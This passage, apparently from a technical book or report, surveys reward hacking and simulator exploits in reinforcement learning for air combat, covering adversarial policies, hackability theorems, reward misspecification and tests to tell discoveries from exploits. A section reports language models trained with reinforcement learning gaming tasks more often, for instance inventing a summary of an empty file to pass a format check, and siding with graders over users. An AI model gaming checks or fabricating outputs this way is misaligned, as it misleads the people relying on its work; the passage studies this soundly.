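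Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected any contact. The simulator then pushed them out, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the ground.

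The length of the simulator's time step matters a great deal. A cell moving at 1 metre per second sinks 1 millimetre into the ground in a step of 1 millisecond, and 10 millimetres in a step of 10 milliseconds. If the simulator treats the ground as a spring, the spring stores a hundred times as much energy when the cell sinks ten times as deep.

The same weakness could affect a missile model. Suppose a missile and its target close at 1,000 metres per second and the simulator checks the distance between them 20 times a second, so they move 50 metres closer between checks. If a hit counts only when the missile is within 10 metres of the target at the moment of a check, the zone in which it can count is 20 metres long, and even a perfectly aimed missile registers a hit only 40 per cent of the time. If the simulator always runs in the same way, a learner could discover a small change of speed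 that makes missiles pass through this zone between checks. On a plot of the fight, this would look like a well-timed evasive manoeuvre.

Fixing one error does not show that the rest of the simulator is sound. The same collection describes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Physicists had carefully checked the energy model it used, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule that out, and the next search found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law.

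### Controls without delay and sensors without error

Simulators can also go wrong by leaving something out. Feldt's omitted the inertia of the hydraulic system, so the brake pressure could jump from zero to full instantly. An aircraft at 100 metres per second passes 10 metres of cable in a tenth of a second, so a controller could switch between full pressure and none at that interval, and the simulated brake would deliver half pressure on average. If the real hydraulics take half a second to build up full pressure and as long to release it, they would reach only 20 per cent before each reversal and average 10 per cent. A controller that had learned to rely on the switching would let the aircraft run off the end.

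Aircraft controls raise the same problem. A policy that acts 50 times a second can alternate between full left and full right aileron. In a simulator whose control surfaces move instantly, this has no penalty and may hold the nose steadier than gentle corrections would. Real control surfaces take time to move, and constant reversals wear out the machinery that drives them. A score for hits and survival doesn't measure these effects, and wouldn't need to if the simulator included the delays.

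Noiseless information is harder to recognise as a fault, because every value the learner receives is correct. Pope and colleagues gave their flying policies the opponent's exact angle of attack and its exact rates of roll, pitch and yaw. An aircraft usually rolls before it turns, so the exact roll rate reveals a turn before the flight path changes. The policies also received the changes in several of the opponent's values over the previous 10 steps, or a fifth of a second.

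Changes calculated from successive sensor readings are very sensitive to error. If a sensor can misplace an opponent by 10 feet in either direction, the movement measured between two readings can be wrong by 20 feet. If the readings are a fifth of a second apart, the estimated speed can be wrong by up to 100 feet per second. A policy trained on exact values can learn to respond to tiny changes that would mostly be noise with a real sensor.

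### A difference of one part in a million

Differences of about a millionth between graphics processors changed the winner of some fights. Pope and colleagues suspected that these differences arose because the processors round numbers differently, but they had not confirmed this.

A difference of a millionth can change the result of a fight because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so the difference can grow. If it doubles every second, it reaches about 1 after 20 seconds, and by then the two fights are different. Adding up the differences without this growth would not explain a changed result, because a 300-second fight has 15,000 decisions, and 15,000 millionths make only 0.015.

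As a remedy, the team trained its policies with inputs truncated to six decimal places and control commands truncated to two. Commands of 0.734218 and 0.734219 then both become 0.73. This makes divergence rarer but still possible. If commands were evenly spread, two that differ by a millionth would fall on opposite sides of a multiple of 0.01 about once in 10,000 times, and truncation would then widen their difference to 0.01. With four controls and 50 actions a second, that would happen about once every 50 seconds.

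The agent fought about as well with the coarser commands. In 300 evaluation fights, the last version with no decimals cut won 111 more than it lost, and the first version with decimals cut in all its policies won 116 more than it lost. The later decimal places could change the result of a particular fight, but the agent's general skill did not depend on them.

This fragility would have become a simulator exploit if the learner had settled on a manoeuvre that worked only with one processor's rounding. Even without an exploit, a recording of one spectacular fight is weak evidence that a manoeuvre works, because the same agent might have lost that fight on another machine.

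### An agent trained with ten times the health

Pope and colleagues report no exploit of the F-16 flight model, but they describe a fault caused by training in a simulation whose rules differed from the contest's. Training fights often ended very soon after one aircraft aimed its gun at the other, so the shooting policies had few examples to learn from. The team therefore gave both aircraft ten times their normal health.

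In the final against Heron Systems, the agent usually did not survive the first exchange of head-on fire. It was in a firing position 7 per cent more often than Heron's agent, but from further away, so it did less damage each time. Inside 800 feet it seemed to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position in the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Many fights ended with Heron's aircraft almost destroyed.

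Under the damage formula, this habit made little difference in training but much more in the contest. If the aircraft close at 1,500 feet per second, breaking off a perfectly aimed pass at 800 feet instead of 500 loses 0.19 units of damage. That is 19 per cent of an opponent's health under the contest's rules, but less than 2 per cent when the opponent has ten times as much. With so much health on both sides, there would nearly always be another exchange to prepare for.

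Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health caused the habit, but they did not retrain the agent with normal health to check. They add that the agent received no information about the opponent's health and no reward for reducing it, so it could not detect when one more second of fire would win. They also suggest that its caution would be an advantage where self-preservation matters most.

### Winning through an opponent's fault

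A learner can also win because its opponent malfunctions. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that one evolved player won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. The other programs expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The score counted these forfeits as wins. The same move would have wasted a turn against a program that stored only a list of the occupied squares.

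Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, deliberately searched for such weaknesses. Their victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. They kept each victim's network fixed and trained a new opponent, the adversary, for only 20 million steps, with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. The adversary had no access to the inside of the victim's network during training.

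Freezing the victim changes the learning problem. In a contest, the next state depends on the current state s, the learner's action a and the opponent's action v:

next state = T(s, a, v)

When the opponent follows a fixed policy, its actions depend only on what it observes, so it is part of the learner's environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore search for its weaknesses just as it would search for errors in the simulator.

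In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker stood up and got in the way, and won 47 per cent of the time. The adversary won 86 per cent of the time without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which could see where the adversary's joints were, fell over without being touched.

The researchers checked whether any strange opponent would have the same effect. A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1 per cent of the time. They then blinded the runner by replacing what it observed of the blocker's position with a constant, typical value:

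| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent does worse against an ordinary blocker but is almost completely protected against the adversary. The adversary's posture was therefore an input that happened to make the runner's network respond disastrously, and the adversary was no better at blocking in general.

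The effect was weaker in a sumo contest, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel stably in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of fights. Against two other victims, trained in the same way from different random starting points, the adversaries won only 62 and 45 per cent of fights, less than ordinary opponents did.

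Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's wins to around 10 per cent, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both kept more of that skill, though the ordinary blocker's share of wins still rose from just under half to 57 per cent. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner up, which is at least a form of blocking, and the researchers took this as a sign that more training of this kind might eventually help.

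They suggested that victims are more vulnerable when an adversary controls more of what they observe. Adversaries did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, than between humanoids, which take 24. But Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that learned policies remain vulnerable even when observations are few and show the complete state of the environment. In air combat, a dozen numbers describe an opposing aircraft quite well, three each for its position, velocity, attitude and rates of rotation, but the shortness of this description does not by itself protect a learned policy.

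An air combat learner that trains against a scripted enemy, like Gleave and colleagues' adversary, faces a fixed opponent, can fight it as often as the computer allows, and gets points for whatever makes that opponent lose. The enemy aircraft in Dantas and colleagues' missile simulation and in Toubman's experiments followed such scripts. If a scripted enemy always turns away at a certain range, for example, a learner can win by triggering the turn, and the win rate alone would not show whether it had learned good tactics. Self-play, like the two-sided learning in the X-31 project, avoids a fixed opponent, but it can still leave weaknesses, as it did in the runner that fell over at the sight of a blocker lying down.

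### Winning without looking

A learner can also win without looking at the battlefield if the enemy is predictable. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used benchmark for comparing methods of training teams, consists of 14 small battles from the video game *StarCraft II*. Each learner controls one unit of an army, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy. By 2022 the best methods were winning most of the battles nearly every time.

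Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how much those wins depended on reacting to events. They trained policies that received only the current time step and the identity of their own unit. With no information about friends, enemies or damage, such a policy can only learn what to do at each time step.

In several battles, these blind policies won as often as policies with full information. In others they did clearly worse but still won a large share of games. They failed completely in only four battles, including one in which six units must hold a narrow corridor against 24. The result also depended on the training algorithm. In a battle against 64 enemies, a blind policy learned nothing with one algorithm and did well with another.

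This was possible because the armies, their starting positions and the enemy's script barely changed from one fight to the next. If every fight begins the same way and the enemy responds the same way, some fixed list of actions works as well as any policy that observes the battle. The experiment shows that in many of the battles, a high win rate was not evidence that the earlier policies, which could observe the battle, had learned to react to an enemy. It does not prove that those policies had memorised a fixed list of actions.

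Ellis and colleagues replaced the benchmark with one that draws new armies and starting positions at random for every fight. Blind policies failed on the new benchmark, and the leading methods, which had nearly solved the original, did poorly in many of the new battles.

Simulated dogfights can have the same flaw if they always begin from the same few positions. Pope and colleagues took it seriously enough to add random variations to the contest's starting positions when they trained later versions of their agent. They also evaluated each version against three different opponents, with 100 fights against each. The table gives wins minus losses for three of the versions, under the team's own numbering:

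| Version | Against an early version | Against the conservative shooter | Against the aggressive shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9b, entered in the contest | +49 | +36 | +49 |
| 10 | +43 | +12 | +36 |
| 11b | +47 | +43 | +36 |

Versions 10 and 11b perform almost equally against the early version but differ by 31 fights against the conservative shooter. Version 9b does better than 11b against one of the shooters and worse against the other, so the choice of test opponent can decide which agent looks best.

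When the early version fought itself, the team recorded 58 wins and 18 losses, even though the team had flown every starting position from both sides. Two identical agents should finish about level, so the two copies may not have flown under identical conditions. Small differences in the results against the early version therefore deserve little weight.

All three test opponents came from Lockheed's own laboratory. The team chose them because they resembled earlier versions of its competitors' agents. Version 9b had the best total against them, but none of them prepared it for an agent that kept firing inside 800 feet.

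## Does stronger optimisation make a flawed score worse?

When an agent flies badly, its designers usually train it for longer, enlarge its network or give it finer control. If the score is flawed, the stronger agent may serve them worse. The argument for this has three premises:

- The score and the intended objective rank some behaviours in opposite orders.
- A stronger learner can reach more behaviours, including more of those that the score misranks.
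- Training then settles on behaviour that scores higher but does worse on the intended objective.

The claim about rankings is mathematical and nearly always true. The other two depend on the learner and the task, and experiments only sometimes support them.

### Almost every score misranks something

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state the condition exactly. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ with

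J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. A tie under either reward does not count.

Suppose a combat score gives 1 point for a kill, while the designers also care about the risk to their own aircraft:

| Policy | Score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from behind | 1 | 1 |
| Attack head-on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Avoid the fight | 0 | 0 |
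| Toss a coin, then attack from behind or avoid the fight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the coin toss, the score and the designers' values form an unhackable pair. The two attacks get the same score although the designers value them differently, but no policy scores higher than one the designers value more. Adding the coin toss makes the pair hackable, because it scores less than the head-on attack (0.5 against 1) even though the designers value it more (0.5 against 0.4).

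Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens when the set contains every stochastic policy, meaning any policy that may choose its actions at random. Two rewards are then unhackable only in the trivial cases where they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so a small change in those frequencies changes the return only slightly. If a score ties two policies that the designers value differently, making the better one slightly worse gives it the lower score even though the designers still prefer it. For example, an agent that attacks from behind 99 per cent of the time and otherwise avoids the fight scores 0.99, just below the head-on attack, but is worth more than twice as much to the designers.

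The proof still holds if designers ignore policies that no good learner would end up with, whether they limit the set to policies within a small margin of the best score or to policies with very little randomness.

The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as a dozen finished agents. For any objective, some score ranks the list differently without being constant or reversing any pair. The list must contain at least three policies, whose action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The theorem originally required only two different policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. If the designers value one of two policies more, a score can only rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them, so no score meets all three conditions. The same paper proves a similar impossibility for errors in a world model, a model of how the environment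 responds to actions, and finds no such exception for finite lists.

The exception does not make a suitable score easy to find. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, which its owner values equally. A score that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only a single room, such as the attic, is hackable because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning both others. Their rough rule is that a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any single detail in the score. A combat score that leaves out collisions, debris and damage to one's own aircraft would probably fail that test.

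Hackability shows only that some change of policy would raise the score while making behaviour worse. In the combat example, a learner that starts with the coin toss could raise its score to 1 by attacking head-on, which the designers would regret, or by attacking from behind, which they would welcome. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired score. This makes it a much more practical test of whether the second policy scores higher than the first but performs worse.

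### Nine flawed scores

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger learners make such trades. They built nine flawed scores for four simulations, in which learners controlled some of the cars on a busy road, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari video game *Riverraid*. They trained each learner on a flawed score and measured the result with a separate formula, the true reward.

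They distinguished three kinds of flaw. A misweighted score includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. An ontological flaw replaces one measure of a concept with another, and a flaw of scope measures the right thing over too small an area. In the main experiments, they made learners stronger by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | Flaw in the score | Kind | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
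|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
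| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the learner's behaviour changed suddenly once its network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

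The clearest example is a road where cars join from a slip road. The designers wanted short commutes, but the score measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disruption, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that traffic on the main road never had to slow down.

Some invented figures show how this can raise the score. Suppose 18 cars on the main road travel at 18 metres per second while 2 cars merge at 15, giving an average speed of 17.7. If the 2 cars stop, the other 18 can travel at 20, and the average rises to 18. Over a kilometre, the average journey takes 57 seconds when the cars merge, but 110 seconds if the 2 stopped cars wait ten minutes and then drive the kilometre at 20 metres per second.

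A team that tested only small networks would have seen speed and commuting time improve together, with no hint of what a larger network would do. Checking whether the score and the true reward normally agree would not have been enough either. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 runs of each policy they examined and usually found a strong positive correlation, even in cases where larger networks did worse. The correlation covers only the situations that a policy actually gets into. If a policy always merges, its runs contain no information about what happens when cars refuse to. (They also tried detectors for such changes in behaviour, with mixed success.)

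Two of the five failures did well by the standards their scores described, and count as failures only because the researchers chose a wider objective. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Many doctors would call that treatment better. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because restrictions without visible illness are politically damaging. The researchers also designed the flaws, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary scores go wrong.

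Besides network size, they tested three other kinds of strength, each in only one simulation. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the score about the same but lowered the true reward. More frequent testing for infection, which gave the epidemic learner better information, slightly lowered the true reward with no clear effect on the score. The third experiment tested longer training in *Riverraid*.

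### The flying game

*Riverraid* is the closest of these simulations to air combat, because the learner flies an armed plane and has to survive. The learner sees the screen and chooses among 18 combinations of moving and shooting.

One of the flawed scores rewarded a "pacifist run", Pan and colleagues' term for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which players mostly raise by destroying enemies. Larger networks improved on both, even though the two seem to conflict, because they manoeuvred better and survived longer, and the game also gives points for passing checkpoints.

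Some of the agents, however, exploited a simulator bug that could stop the plane at the start of a level while the game clock kept running. A plane that went nowhere survived and earned a high pacifist score. Pan and colleagues do not report how many agents did this or whether larger networks did it more often. An upward trend across all the agents is therefore weak evidence that any particular one can fly.

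The other flawed score put too little weight on smooth movement. Enlarging the network did not lower the true reward, so the summary of results lists no misalignment for this score. But when a learner trained for longer on it, the true reward rose at first and then fell, which tests of larger networks alone would not have shown. If this case counts, the true reward fell in six of the nine cases.

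### Why a result can rise and then fall

People associate a rise followed by a fall with Goodhart's law, popularly understood to mean that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with geometry.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted. Together, these points form a solid with flat sides, and every corner corresponds to a policy without randomness. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the score and the objective measures how different they are. When the angle is zero, the score and the objective rank all policies identically.

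An example with two behaviours shows what happens during training. Suppose a fighter can fire at its opponent from behind or head-on, and the score gives 1 point for each second of either. The designers also value a second from behind at 1, but they value a second head-on at −0.5 because it is dangerous. The fighter has 12 units of effort per fight. Each second of firing from behind uses 2 units, because getting behind an opponent is harder, and each second head-on uses 1.

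| Stage of training | Seconds behind | Seconds head-on | Score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Effort limit reached | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Highest score | 0 | 12 | 12 | −6 |

At first the aircraft has effort to spare, and the steepest way to raise the score is to do more of both, which also helps the designers. The first stretch of training always helps if the angle is less than 90 degrees (here it is about 72) and training starts away from the sides of the solid.

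At the effort limit, the path of training has to turn. The aircraft can now raise its score only by giving up one second behind its opponent for two seconds head-on. Each exchange adds 1 to the score and takes 2 from the value to the designers. The formulas for score and value haven't changed, but every remaining way to raise the score lowers the value. Training may reach several such limits, and each turn brings another risk that the value will fall. The gains in score also shrink as the path turns further from the direction in which the score rises fastest, which makes a fall in value more likely late in training.

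Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a flawed score more strongly eventually lowers the true reward. They used small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. They created flawed scores by mixing each true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions, then made the policy favour high-scoring actions more and more strictly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The effect was milder when learners discounted future rewards more heavily.

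So about four in five cases had no such fall. This is evidence against the claim that harder optimisation of a flawed score usually makes the result worse. It does not show that the results were good, because a result that rises only from 10 per cent of the best possible value to 12 per cent also has no fall.

### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. The designers choose an angle θ and assume that their true objective lies no further than this from the score. Training stops when

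gain in score ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the score's direction

Beyond that point, at least one objective within the angle could get worse. In the fighter example, the length is √2, or 1.41, and θ is 72 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.34. The first stretch of training gains 1.41 points per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. After the turn, the gain drops to 0.45, and training stops with a value of 2 instead of continuing to −6.

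If the designers had trusted their score more and set θ at 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37 and the rule would never have stopped training. Setting θ too large is safe but stops training too soon.

The rule prevented the fall in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it guards against a fall in every objective within the angle, and most of them would have continued to improve. Even in the fighter example, stopping gives a value of 2, while the best possible policy, with 6 seconds behind and none head-on, is worth 6. Karwowski and colleagues recommend stopping early mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. They also use the angle to derive a form of regularised training.

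An air combat team could estimate its agent's action frequencies from simulated fights, though this would take a lot of computation and the estimates would be noisy. Finding θ is harder, because experts would have to judge enough policies to estimate how far the score is from what they want, and they may not yet have seen the manoeuvre on which the two differ.

### When a stronger learner does better on both counts

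Many engineers would object that more training usually improves both the score and the result, and the evidence often supports them. Four of the nine flawed scores that Pan and colleagues studied did no harm as networks grew, and Skalse and colleagues accept that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice.

Whether a flawed score does harm depends on what the learner has to give up to raise it, as well as on the formula. In the fighter example, if the designers valued a second of head-on firing at 0.8 instead of −0.5, the score would still be wrong, but further training would help because the value to them would rise from 7.2 at the effort limit to 9.6 at the highest score. At the limit, the learner gives up one second behind to gain two seconds head-on, which is worthwhile whenever the designers value a second head-on more than half as much as a second behind.

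A flawed score is fairly safe while a learner is still weak, because the learner can improve at everything at once. Some flawed scores also require the skills that the designers want. For example, a *Riverraid* agent needed to manoeuvre well to survive without shooting, and those manoeuvres took it past the checkpoints.

Stronger optimisation can even remove a problem. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the shaping reward drew new learners towards an early death, although it did not change which policy was best. A learner that can estimate long-term rewards has a reason not to follow the shaping reward there.

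The objection is weakest when the learner can suddenly do something new. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that, when better optimised, discovered cartwheeling and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Experience with weaker learners gives little warning of such a change, so a long record of improvement in both the score and the intended behaviour is not strong evidence that the next increase in optimisation will be safe.

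### Evidence from language models

The question has become more pressing because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after such training. In every pair, the trained model gamed its instructions more often, by a relative 32 to 170 per cent. An increase of 170 per cent would take a model from gaming 20 tasks in 100 to gaming 54.

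Gaming increased by far the most on coding tasks, by 301 per cent on average against 43 per cent for the others. Much of the models' training had been on mathematics and code. In one test, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The automatic check looked only at the format of the answers, so a model could game it by inventing a summary of the missing article. Some models without the reasoning training could not get far enough in such tasks to game them, which fits the premise that stronger learners reach more exploits. But the study does not compare the extra gaming with the extra tasks that the stronger models could do properly, so it does not show that they were worse overall.

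Giving the same model more time to reason had a much weaker effect than more training. All six models in that comparison gamed more with high effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one type of task in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning.

Training may also teach a model to aim at the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not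 find the effect. Olmo models also had the smallest increase in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparison, so the effect may depend on how developers train each model.

The variety of the training tasks may account for such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model.

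Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training episodes, split evenly across environments. With 10 environments, the learner can practise a trick that works in only one of them for at most 100 episodes. With 100 environments, that limit falls to 10. In either case, the learner can practise a strategy that works everywhere in all 1,000 episodes. The same is true of useful general skills, such as arithmetic, so variety does not favour reward-seeking alone.

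### What applies to a learner that flies

The hackability theorem applies to flight control with little change. Its proof assumes finitely many states and actions, while flight simulators treat position and control as continuous. But the coin-toss combat example does not depend on that assumption, and dividing the sky into smaller cells would not remove the problem. Most combat learners also choose actions partly at random during training, so the finite-list exception does not cover them.

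Pan and colleagues' results are a reason to expect sudden changes when a flight learner gets a larger network, longer training or finer controls. They do not show how often this will happen, and published work on air combat provides little evidence. Lockheed Martin's team compared 13 versions of its agent and found that cutting decimal places from the control commands made little difference to its results. But the team measured wins under the contest's rules, so those results would not have shown whether finer control made the agent more reckless in ways the contest ignored.

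The language-model figures, including the 301 per cent increase in gamed coding tasks, cannot be used to estimate how many simulator exploits a longer-trained fighter will find. A language model can read its instructions, and sometimes the code that will grade it, and it has learned from human writing what a test is. A typical flight policy receives angles, speeds and distances, with no description of a grader to reason about, so it can find an exploit only by performing it in flight and receiving the points.

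The argument about varied training does apply, and it doesn't require such knowledge. Training against many opponents from many starting positions makes it harder to benefit from one opponent's weakness or from a memorised list of actions. For the same reason, it favours any exploit that works in every fight. A gap in the damage rule or an error in the flight model exists against every opponent, so adding opponents would not have discouraged Heron's agent from attacking head-on.

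## Telling a discovery from an exploit

A new tactic and an exploit differ in what their success depends on, but both appear in the training records as a high score and a surprising manoeuvre. Repeating the fight does not distinguish them, because a reliable exploit works every time.

Every simulated fight leaves out some costs, some physics and some of the ways an opponent could respond. This suggests a counterfactual criterion. A manoeuvre is a discovery if it keeps its advantage when experimenters restore what the simulation omitted, and an exploit if the advantage disappears. The advantage is a comparison with the best known alternative under the same conditions:

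advantage = V(manoeuvre) − V(best alternative)

where V is the value of the result to the designers. The comparison is necessary because a restored condition usually makes every manoeuvre less effective. Suppose a new attack succeeds in 70 per cent of fights and the standard attack in 50 per cent. With realistic sensor errors, the rates fall to 45 and 25 per cent. The new attack has lost over a third of its successes, but its advantage is still 20 points. If the rates had fallen to 30 and 40 per cent, the advantage would have come from the perfect sensors.

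### Three hard cases

A post-stall turn slows the X-31 quickly because the wing produces a great deal of drag beyond the stall. If the aircraft slows from 500 to 250 feet per second, it loses three quarters of its kinetic energy. To regain that speed by diving, it would have to lose about 2,900 feet of height, ignoring drag and thrust. A score based on average angles, like the classifier system's, does not directly penalise an aircraft for ending a turn slow and vulnerable.

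The simulated turn is a simulator exploit if it is impossible in real airflow. Even if it is possible, its value depends on the kind of fight. The turn may win a duel by giving the X-31 a quick shot, but lose to an opponent who avoids the shot and attacks while the X-31 is slow, or to a second enemy aircraft. An air force that expects duels could reasonably call the turn a discovery, while one that expects fights with many aircraft could reject it.

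For a head-on pass, the main omission is the risk of collision. Suppose an agent destroys its opponent in 75 per cent of head-on passes without a collision and loses its own aircraft in the other 25 per cent. In a turning fight, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. A collision destroys both aircraft and happens with probability c. If the enemy aircraft is worth 1 and the agent's own is worth w, a pass is worth

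(1 − c)(0.75 − 0.25w) + c(1 − w)

A turning fight is worth 0.6 − 0.4w, and refusing to fight is worth 0.

| Value of own aircraft (w) | The head-on pass is the best choice |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | at any risk of collision |
| 1 | if the risk is below 60% |
| 2 | if the risk is below 20% |
| 3 | never |

With a cheap uncrewed aircraft, the pass keeps its advantage even if a collision is certain. With a crewed aircraft worth three times the enemy's, the pass is no better than refusing to fight. Part of the dispute about Heron's tactic is about how much the aircraft is worth, w. A better simulator could measure the probability of a collision, c, but it could not measure w.

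An agent can also win because its opponent flies into the ground. *ACE*, Greco's master's thesis on learned dogfighting, describes a zero-sum reward, in which one aircraft's gain is always the other's loss. If only one aircraft crashes, the other gets a fixed bonus, whatever caused the crash.

Experimenters can check whether the learner is causing the crashes by flying the same opponent from the same positions against a harmless aircraft. If the opponent crashes in 20 per cent of those fights and in 22 per cent against the learner, the learner has caused very few of the crashes. A rise to 60 per cent would show that the learner contributes, but perhaps only by triggering a fault in the opponent's network, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments. As a further test, experimenters could make the opponent fly competently near the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights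 Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the F-16 has a system that takes control when the pilot is not steering clear of an impending crash. If the opponent had this system, most wins that depended on its carelessness would disappear. The learner could still win by forcing the opponent to choose between hitting the ground and pulling up into the learner's line of fire.

Whether the crashes count as real wins depends on the purpose. They have some value against an enemy that flies without such a system, but very little for an air force that wants new gunnery tactics.

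To apply the criterion, experimenters also have to know what the simulation left out. Some tests work only if they already suspect a particular omission, while others can reveal one that nobody has thought of.

### Breaking up the score and measuring something else

The cheapest test is to look at where the points came from. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, describe an open simulator for missile combat beyond visual range. Its reward is a weighted sum,

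r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

with terms for position, altitude, missile launches, missile hits, survival, winning and so on. The interface gives the value of each term separately, so researchers can plot them.

Suppose two policies each score 100 points. The first gets 80 from hits and wins and 20 from position, while the second gets 10 from hits and wins and 90 from position and altitude. Despite the equal scores, the second policy is collecting small rewards without finishing fights.

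Sun and Tan offer the breakdown as a diagnostic tool but do not report catching an exploit with it. Greco used a similar breakdown of the reward during training. The reward for general positioning stayed noisy, but the terms for holding the opponent in the weapons engagement zone and for destroying it became active more often. This increase was evidence that the agent was learning to attack as well as to survive.

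A breakdown of the score by term cannot reveal a problem that no term measures. It would have shown excellent gun results for Heron's agent but not the near-collisions. For Feldt's aircraft brake, it would have shown a perfect result on every requirement.

Experimenters can look for penalties missing from the reward by measuring outcomes not used in training, such as the closest approach between the aircraft or the load on the airframe. Greco reports the number of shots landed as well as the reward. One agent had an average reward of 0.08 and landed 15 shots, while its opponent had −0.85 and landed 1.7. The first agent's near-zero reward gives little idea of how much it dominated the fights. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from only ten fights and the shot count was not fully independent of training, where the reward included terms for damage and for being in a firing position.

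A measure also loses its independence if designers use it to choose between agents. Suppose a team has 13 versions of an agent, each with a true win rate of 50 per cent, and tests each one in 100 fights. The best result will average about 58 per cent through luck alone. The team needs a new set of fights to find out how good the chosen version is.

### Changing the simulator

Another way to look for an exploit is to fly the finished policy in a second simulator, or in the original one with small changes to factors such as weight, control delay and sensor error. The test has to run the policy itself rather than replay a recording of its control movements, because small differences between simulators grow during a fight and a replay could fail even if the manoeuvre is sound.

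Sun and Tan trained a policy only on a simulated F-16, then used it without further training on four other aircraft. The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed and decides when to fire, while a separate controller moves the control surfaces. They also report results for a scripted policy, called Rule A. Each policy flew 960 fights on each aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent, once with a controller suited to the aircraft and once with the F-16's.

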